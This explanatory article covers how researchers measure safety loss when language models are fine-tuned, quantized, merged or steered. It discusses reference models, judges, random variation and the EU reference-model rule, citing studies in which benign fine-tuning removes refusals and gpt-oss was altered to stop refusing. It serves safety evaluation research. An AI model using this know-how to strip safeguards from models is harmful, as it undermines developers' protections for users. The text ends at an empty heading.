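# Measuring safety loss from model edits: reference models, judges and random variation

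## What it means to say that an edit made a model less safe

An edit is any change to the weights or internal activations of a finished language model. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from them as it processes and generates text. Companies and private users often edit models to suit them to a task or make them cheaper to run. Since 2023, many researchers have reported that edited models comply with harmful requests more often than the originals did, sometimes when nobody intended this. Each report relies on the difference between two measured compliance rates.

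### Building a chat model and changing it afterwards

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't consistently help with requests or decline them. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Safety training teaches it to refuse requests the developer prohibits. This is commonly done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers guide the training, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same kind of preferences more directly. In practice, the stages overlap.

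Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on sparse regions of the weights. If that is right, it would help explain how an edit made for another purpose could disturb refusal.

The parent model is the model before an edit. Fine-tuning continues its training on new examples, adjusting the weights to make each example's answer more probable given its request. This amounts to minimising the sum of −log p(answer | request) over the examples. If the examples contain no harmful requests, no term in that sum concerns them, so fine-tuning does nothing to protect refusals.

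Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix.

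Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models without further training, so a merged model has more than one parent. The simplest method is a weighted average, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and λ lies between 0 and 1. Some people merge models for safety. For example, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

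Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text but leaves its weights unchanged, so turning steering off restores the parent model. A typical method adds a vector v, which represents a trait such as formality, to the activations h at a chosen layer, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16, by rounding every weight to one of a few permitted values. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The aim is to save memory, and any change in behaviour is a side effect. Edits can also be combined. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, loaded their models in 4-bit form and then fine-tuned them with LoRA.

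### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a chat model and wants to know whether it is now less safe. A tester gives the same list of harmful requests to the edited model and to a reference model, whose score will be subtracted from the edited model's. Here the reference is the parent, the model before fine-tuning. Both models generate answers one token at a time, choosing each token according to computed probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, but above zero it sometimes chooses others, so it may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

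A judge then labels every answer as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a list of stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with written instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes an answer and the request behind it and returns 1 if the answer meets the criteria for harm and 0 if it does not. Averaging the labels over N requests x₁ to x_N gives the attack success rate of a model M:

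ASR(M) = (1/N) × Σ J(M(xᵢ), xᵢ)

The name comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. The formula works just as well for a request in plain words, and the name has stuck there too. The safety delta is the difference between two such rates:

safety delta = ASR(edited model) − ASR(reference model)

If the judge marks 12 of 400 answers from the reference model as harmful and 60 of 400 from the edited one, the rates are 3% and 15%. The delta is +12 percentage points, and a positive delta means the edited model is less safe than the reference model.

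Some studies report refusals instead, and the two are easy to confuse. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. One minus that rate is the share it does not decline, which includes rambling, evasive and useless answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grade the answers for this reason:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

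"Refused" is 0 or 1. The other two terms, specific and convincing, are marked from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse but earns 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.375. A count of non-refusals would score the same answer as 1. The choice of measure matters for deltas because an edit can change one measure and barely change the other. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose with further training, while the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed much less.

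### The usual test sets and judges

Studies in this area often use the same few test sets. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 520 harmful instructions in its public version, and any reasonable attempt to carry one out counts as a success. HEx-PHI (Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instruction benchmark) has 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a version with 300 instructions in 10 categories. *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and includes classifiers to judge the answers. *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), has 440 requests, 10 for each of 44 topics, and answers are judged on whether they give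 substantial help, even if they include disclaimers. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts with checkable answers, in addition to its graded score.

In this role, Llama Guard is a judge without a test set of its own. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe against a written list of risk categories. Users can change the definition of harm by substituting a different list.

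### The 2023 result that set the pattern

In 2023 Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models with a guide that encouraged developers to fine-tune them, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. That October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the models' safety training would survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a hundred deliberately harmful examples removed most of it. More troubling, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it.

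For that experiment they used two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca has some 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated, and Dolly has about 15,000 that employees of the company Databricks wrote. They first removed the examples that touched on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a user who takes no precautions. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through each collection, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

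The test was a new set of 330 harmful instructions, which became HEx-PHI. Each model answered at temperature zero. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully carries out the prohibited request), using the request, the relevant usage policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it is an attack success rate (ASR) with a strict threshold.

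| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after | Safety delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | +15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | +11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | +26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | +19.4 |

In the Alpaca results, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 1 fully harmful answer in 330 to 53, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 18 to 105. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety as measured by the difference (87 more harmful answers, against 52 for Llama), but Llama lost far more as measured by the ratio (a 53-fold rise against a sixfold one). If Llama had given two harmful answers before the edit instead of one, its ratio would have been only about 27. Differences are therefore more stable than ratios when the starting rate is close to zero.

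Qi and colleagues also checked their judge, GPT-4, against human raters on 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when scores were split into harmful and harmless at 3. The second figure gives some general reassurance about the judge, but it validates a cutoff of 3, and the published rates use a cutoff of 5.

Qi and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, and later studies followed its design of measuring a model before and after an edit and taking the difference. Fraser and colleagues reused the filtered Alpaca and Dolly data on two other small models, with SORRY-Bench as the test, and found a substantial rise in every case. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of two safety-aligned versions of Llama 3 from 0% to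 59.6% and 85.7%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the question to models that process sound. The direction of the effect has been consistent across these studies, but its size has varied. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced a rate of about 16% to about 5% by changing only the training settings.

### Where the subtraction can go wrong

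The counts of 53 harmful answers and 1 describe only those 330 requests. The claim that people draw from them, that fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe, is broader. It concerns an estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs: the two underlying quantities must be comparable, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that adding patients would not fix. For model edits, the reference, the test, the judge or chance can each make the comparison misleading, and the 2023 experiments supply figures for the first three.

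The unedited GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, depending on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after each edit. If they had subtracted the 1.8% rate from the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the measured increase would have been 30.0 points instead of 26.3 for the same edited model. Even a comparison with a well-matched parent doesn't show whether the change came from the particular training data or from fine-tuning at all.

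The choice of test can matter more. On AdvBench, the Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca went from 0% to 5.2%, a third of the increase on the 330 instructions. Part of this difference may come from the judge, because the AdvBench results were scored with a list of refusal phrases and the results on the 330 instructions were scored by GPT-4.

Subtracting the rate before an edit from the rate after it does not simply cancel a judge's mistakes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, several judges labelled the same answers to the 330 instructions, which isolates the judge's effect. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate by 26.3 points according to GPT-4, by 33.3 according to the phrase list, and by 1.8 according to OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit text.

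Results vary by chance because training and sampling involve random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If Llama-2-7B-Chat varied as much, all four deltas in the table would probably still be positive, but the gap of about 4 points between its Alpaca and Dolly results could be due to chance.

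## Which model to compare the edited model with

Qi and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with its parent, so their result measures the combined effect of the training procedure and Alpaca's examples. Anyone who wants to attribute the safety loss to the data needs a different reference model, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a third.

### The score without the edit

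To say that an edit made a model less safe is to make a claim about a score nobody has measured on the edited model: the one it would have had without the edit. Statisticians handle such claims with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be a model's ASR if someone edits it and Y(0) its ASR if nobody does. Then

effect of the edit = Y(1) − Y(0)

A model has either been edited or not, so testers can observe only one of the two outcomes. They have to estimate the other from a different model, the reference.

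Medical researchers have the same problem with patients, who can't both take a drug and not take it, so they compare groups. Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial as an analogy, writing the average three-year outcomes as E[Yᵀ(3)] for a new treatment and E[Yᶜ(3)] for the standard one, where E is an average over the patients to whom the conclusion should apply. Their paper covers attacks through prompts, not changes to the weights, but the same notation works here, with harmful requests in place of patients and the edited and reference models in place of the two treatments.

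A developer can copy a model's weights before editing them and test the copy afterwards, which is impossible with a patient. For the effect of the whole edit, testing the copy gives Y(0) directly, apart from the randomness of sampling. The copy can't isolate the effect of one part of the edit. Fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts, for instance, involves a learning rate, a number of passes through the data, a format for the examples and the transcripts themselves. To learn what the transcripts contributed, the developer has to run the training again with other text in their place.

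A second label makes this precise. Write Y(p, s), where p is 1 if the training procedure ran and s is 1 if it included the suspected ingredient. The edited model's score is then Y(1, 1), the parent's is Y(0, 0), and that of a control edit, which copies the procedure without the ingredient, is Y(1, 0). The total effect splits into two parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

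The first bracket is the ingredient's contribution, and the second is what the procedure does without it. For training data, Y(0, 1) has no meaning, since text can't change a model unless someone trains on it. The data's contribution therefore always depends on the training procedure. The same transcripts might add 3 points at one learning rate and 10 at another, which is plausible given how much Kim and colleagues reduced the harm by changing only the training settings. Because training is partly random, each Y is best understood as an average over seeds, and a single run gives just one of the values being averaged.

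### Six candidates and a worked example

Researchers have at least six kinds of reference model to choose from.

| Reference model | What the delta measures |
|---|---|
| The parent | The effect of the whole edit |
| The pretrained base model | The distance from a model without instruction tuning or safety training |
| A control edit | The effect of the suspected ingredient, given the rest of the procedure |
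| A model of equal ability | The difference in safety from another model that can do about as much |
| The best model already available to the public | What releasing the edited model would add to what people can already get |
| A model built the same way from the start except for one ingredient | The effect of that ingredient, including its influence on later edits |

Take an invented fine-tuned model with an ASR of 12%. Its parent has an ASR of 2%, a control edit 9% and the base model 40%. The safety deltas are:

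- against the parent, 12 − 2 = +10 points
- against the control edit, 12 − 9 = +3 points
- against the base model, 12 − 40 = −28 points

All three are correct. A company about to replace the parent with the edited model should look at the +10, because that is the change its users will experience. A researcher who suspects that the training data is at fault has evidence for only 3 of those 10 points. The other 7 (9 − 2) came from the editing procedure, so cleaning the data would not remove them. The 3-point effect is also harder to establish, because on a test of 400 requests it amounts to only 12 answers.

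The 28-point drop relative to the base model is not evidence that the edit was harmless. The parent's instruction tuning and safety training had lowered the ASR from 40% to 2%, and the edit raised it to 12%. A developer who published only the comparison with the base model would be reporting accurately but hiding that 10-point increase. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements, such as "12% is less than 40%", from evaluative ones, such as "this model is safe", and these figures establish only the descriptive statement.

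Another reason the base model is an awkward reference is that it has no instruction tuning, so its 40% depends heavily on how the tester presents the requests. It is most useful as a rough estimate of how safe an edited model would be if it lost all its safety training.

A control edit needs to match the edit under study closely. If the control uses half as many training steps, the difference between the two models includes the effect of the missing steps. The right control also depends on the type of edit. For fine-tuning, it can be retraining the parent on its own answers, and for steering, it can be adding a random direction of the same size.

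### Building both models from the start

Some factors, such as the pretraining text, enter training too early for a later control edit to isolate their effect. If a developer suspects that the pretraining text determines how a model responds to later fine-tuning, the cleanest comparison is with a second model pretrained on different text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons.

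They trained several models from scratch, each with the same architecture, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. The baseline model trained on all the documents. For the strictest filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. To reach the same total number of tokens, the filtered models went slightly more than once through the remaining text. Even here, the models differ in two ways, because the filtered ones lack some documents and repeat others. Stopping early would have avoided the repetition but given the filtered models less training.

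The team measured accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. As with ASR, a higher score is worse. On the public version of the test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

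O'Brien and colleagues then made the same edits to all the models. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the removed topic for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful material. A safety delta therefore depends on the parent model as well as the edit, and a figure measured on one parent may not hold for another.

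This design takes more compute than most people who study edits have, because each pretraining run covers about 1,800 times as many tokens as the longest fine-tuning run (550 billion against 305 million). O'Brien and colleagues calculated the spread for fine-tuning on the removed topic from four fine-tuning runs on each model, so it doesn't include random variation between pretraining runs. The removed text was anything that contained two listed terms, including some ordinary biology, so it wasn't all "dangerous knowledge". For a more lenient version, the team passed the flagged documents from the final stage through a classifier and removed only 4.96%.

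This outcome also differs from ASR, because the questions test what a model knows, while ASR mostly reflects what it is willing to do. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to comply needs no precise knowledge. Filtering has limits even for knowledge, since their own filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* is thus good evidence that pretraining text affects how much biology a later edit can recover, but weak evidence about refusals.

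### Comparing with what people can already get

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from editing them, so the parent's low ASR is little reassurance. It is more useful to compare the worst version someone could make with the models already in circulation. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made this comparison at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models. They altered the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared it with three models whose weights were already public (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI offers only through its own servers. The scores measure ability at risky tasks, so again higher is worse.

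In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and scored below it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by little:

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
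| Long written answers about biological threats | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin |

On four further tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

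Comparing the altered gpt-oss with other open models measures marginal risk, the danger that its release adds to what already exists. The comparison with o3 helps judge whether the model is below the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so if the altered gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it should be below it too, provided the tests reflect the actual danger.

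Wallace and colleagues also tested something close to a control edit, a version of gpt-oss altered only to stop refusing. The unaltered model scored zero on the test with long written answers because it refused, so a large rise after alteration could come from new ability or just from no longer refusing. The refusal-only version makes it possible to distinguish these two causes. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool.

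The comparison with the open models has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not alter the rival models the way it altered gpt-oss, so their scores understate what a determined person could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is, and correcting it would strengthen the conclusion that the release added little risk. But OpenAI also used limited training data and simple tools. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss, which would weaken the conclusion.

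A small marginal risk is also weak evidence about absolute risk, as Wallace and colleagues point out. If each of five successive releases scores 4 points above the best model before it, every developer can truthfully report a delta of 4, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the starting level. The reference also changes over time. The SecureBio comparison omits Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after the analysis was complete. A delta against the best public model should be reported with a date, because it can shrink from one month to the next even if the edited model doesn't change.

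The study also compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in o4-mini's. After training both models to stop refusing, the team found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. This need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is a much milder step than removing every flagged document. The two models may also differ in size, data and training, any of which could hide an effect. Choosing a reference of equal ability matches the models on one result but leaves the causes of that result uncontrolled. *Deep Ignorance* controlled the causes, so it is the better guide to what filtering does, at least for models of the size it tested.

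### The European rule on reference models

In the European Union, the choice of reference model can determine how much testing a developer has to do. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

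That chapter does allow developers to compare a model with a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the terms separately for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
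- The developer has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safety measures. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
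- The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all at or below those of the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Developers must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model. If the model later stops qualifying as a reference, they have six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

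In return, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of such models are also exempt from publishing summaries. The reference model does not have to be the edited model's parent. A talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

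The benchmark condition is the weak point for edited models. It allows minor gains in capability, which implies that the benchmarks measure ability, so a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing but learned nothing new could match its parent on every one. The condition on known differences covers propensities and safety measures, so it should exclude such a model, but only if the developer has measured refusals or could reasonably have foreseen the loss. Since the 2023 fine-tuning results, a developer would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. "Safe" is also a stronger word than the conditions justify, because a model already on the market in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the code's assessment. The rule for newer models is stricter and seems to exclude any reference model that itself skipped part of the assessment, which would limit the slow upward drift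 that Wallace and colleagues describe.

Few companies come under these rules. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

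### What has to match on both sides

A well-chosen reference is of little use if testers treat the two models differently. GovAI, in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The same can happen inside a single study. Chouldechova and colleagues write a model's answer to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ stands for the settings: the system prompt, the temperature, the decoding method, the maximum length of an answer and so on. With J as the judge, a clean delta changes L and keeps φ and J fixed:

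safety delta = average of J(L_edited(P; φ), P) − average of J(L_reference(P; φ), P)

If φ differs between the two terms, the delta mixes the effect of the edit with that of the settings. Six things need to be identical:

- The checkpoint, meaning the exact saved version of the weights. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those for the released one. The EU code likewise specifies that "model" means a single version whenever it compares models.
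- The numerical precision. Subtracting the score of a 16-bit parent from that of a model fine-tuned in 4-bit form, such as those of Fraser and colleagues, would add the effect of quantization to the delta.
- The chat template, the fixed text and markers that software places around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A model trained with one template may behave differently with another.
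- The system prompt, even if it is empty. Changing it alone moved the unedited GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by several points in the 2023 experiments.
- Decoding, which covers the temperature, any other sampling rules, the maximum length and the number of answers per request. For recent models it is sensible to add the reasoning effort and the available tools. Wallace and colleagues treat gpt-oss without browsing as the closest match to the open models they tested.
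- The judge, including its version, its instructions and the cutoff for calling an answer harmful. Using one judge is necessary but not sufficient, because it may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

Sometimes the edit is itself a change to one of these settings. A study of quantization, for example, has to vary the precision but should hold the other five fixed. Other edits come with a new setting, as when a company fine-tunes a model with its own chat template. Testing the original and fine-tuned models with both templates gives four scores, which show how much of the change comes from the weights, how much comes from the template, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

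Some reference models can't be matched exactly to the edited model's prompt format, because a base model usually has no chat template and a rival company's model has its own. Using a shared template could make either reference look safer or less safe than it is in normal use. It is fairer to run each model in the format its developer intended and to describe the delta as a comparison of weights and format together.

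## Controls for fine-tuning: separating the data from the training procedure

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent can't separate the effect of the training examples from the effect of the training procedure. The procedure has at least four parts. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. The batch size is the number of examples in each update. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the data. An adapter, such as LoRA's pair of thin matrices, limits which parameters training can change.

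*When Safety Routing Breaks* shows that the effect of the data can depend strongly on the training procedure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 6.2% before any edit. Training all its weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised this to 75.4%, and training them on 5,000 raised it to 71.2%. With LoRA, the corresponding rates were 2.4% and 44.8%. Adding 4,900 examples therefore lowered the ASR by 4.2 points when all the weights were trained, but raised it by 42.4 points with LoRA. The gap between 75.4% and 2.4% cannot be attributed to LoRA alone, because the LoRA runs also used four times the learning rate and a larger batch.

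### A control edit for each suspect

Each part of a run needs its own control edit, and most parts are hard to change alone.

| Suspected cause | Control edit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | Same recipe, different examples | The two sets should match in number and length |
| New content in the answers | Same recipe and questions, with the parent's own answers | The weights may hardly move |
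| Learning rate | Same run at a lower rate | The model may also learn less of its task |
| Batch size | Same run with larger batches | The number of updates falls |
| Number of epochs | Same run, stopped earlier | Many recipes lower the learning rate as they go, so a model saved partway differs from the result of a shorter run |
| Adapter | Same examples, with all weights trained | Each method usually needs its own learning rate |

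The batch-size problem is simple arithmetic:

updates = examples × epochs / batch size

A model trained on 14,624 examples for five epochs receives about 1,140 updates with a batch size of 64 and about 4,570 with a batch size of 16. When comparing batch sizes, a tester can hold either the epochs or the updates fixed, and it is best to run both versions. Comparisons between datasets are also affected because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, the larger dataset brings more updates if the batch size and the number of epochs stay the same.

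When a change in the training recipe also changes how much the model learns, the fair comparison is between models that perform the task equally well, because a recipe that taught the model nothing would also preserve its safety.

### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on Alpaca. They used a random subset of Alpaca so that both datasets had 14,624 examples. Every run used 4-bit weights, LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 64 and five epochs. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after every epoch, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 edited models. Each model answered the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, and the benchmark's judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model, labelled the answers.

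After the initial rise, the share of requests fulfilled stayed high or kept rising with further epochs. The datasets were not perfectly matched, because Dolly's examples are longer. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same data, a Dolly run cost $37.95 and an Alpaca run cost $17.42. Any difference between the Dolly and Alpaca results could therefore reflect the amount of text as well as its content.

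As a control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer every question in both datasets, then trained the same model on its own answers, again with five seeds. These models fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the ones trained on the original answers. After one epoch on its own answers to Dolly's questions, the model was safer than before the edit, but after enough further training it was slightly less safe. They conclude that the content or format of the data is the main cause of the safety loss.

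The control does rule out several other explanations. It used the same 4-bit weights, LoRA, optimiser, number of updates and questions, and it did little harm. Human authorship of the original answers can't be the common cause either, because an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written, but only Dolly's were.

Replacing the answers has a second effect, however: it greatly reduces how far the weights have reason to move. Training follows the gradient ∇log p(y | x), the direction of weight change that most quickly makes answer y to question x more probable. Suppose the model wrote the answers itself, sampling at temperature 1. Averaged over all the answers it could have written, the gradient at the start of training is zero:

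Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log p = ∇p / p, and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A model therefore has nothing systematic to learn from its own answers. The weights still drift, because the dataset contains only one sampled answer per question and the model can memorise it over five epochs. Sampling at a lower temperature would also push the model towards answers that were already likely. This drift may explain the small loss of safety at the end.

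The control removes both the new content and most of the change in the weights. Dolly's answers might contain something that specifically undermines refusal, or any text that changed the weights as much might do the same damage. Two further controls could separate these explanations. One would train the model on answers to the same questions from another model with strong safety training, and the other would raise the learning rate on the self-written answers until the weights changed as much as they did on Dolly. Fraser and colleagues ran the control only on the Llama model, so the result may not hold for Mistral.

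### Did these models have safety training to lose?

What the experiment shows depends on which checkpoints it started from. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to repositories whose names lack the word "Instruct". The Llama footnote links to Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, which is a different model from *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct*. Meta's sample code has the first continue the phrase "The key to life is" and the second reply to a chat message, and NVIDIA also lists them separately. The Mistral link lacks "Instruct" too, although elsewhere in their paper Fraser and colleagues use the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for a model that another group tested.

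Pretrained base models are the more likely starting point because two links both point to them. The links could still be wrong and the description right, and checking this would require the original code or logs.

The change reflects a loss of learned refusals if the models were instruction-tuned. If they were base models, they had received no safety training, and a low starting fulfillment rate would mostly reflect an inability to follow instructions. Given a harmful request, a base model may add more requests in the same style or wander off the subject, and the SORRY-Bench judge would mark the request as unfulfilled in either case. Training on Dolly would teach the model to answer questions, including harmful ones. Training on its own rambling continuations would not, so its rate would stay low. Base models could therefore show both the large rise and the small one without any loss of safety.

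The published pattern therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. Reading the unedited models' answers would help, because an instruction-tuned model should often refuse explicitly. Repeating the runs from the Instruct checkpoints would be better. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in the study that was certainly a chat model, became safer after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service appears to apply its own safety measures.

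A later study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), avoids the ambiguity by starting from the instruction-tuned versions of four models. The researchers trained them with LoRA on school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. Llama-3.2-1B again became less safe on average. Two models with 8 billion weights, one Llama and one Qwen, ended about as safe as they began, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model improved. The result for Llama-3.2-1B supports the earlier finding from a known starting point, though with different data and a different judge. The self-written-answers control has not been checked in the same way.

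### Better settings and a dataset that did no harm

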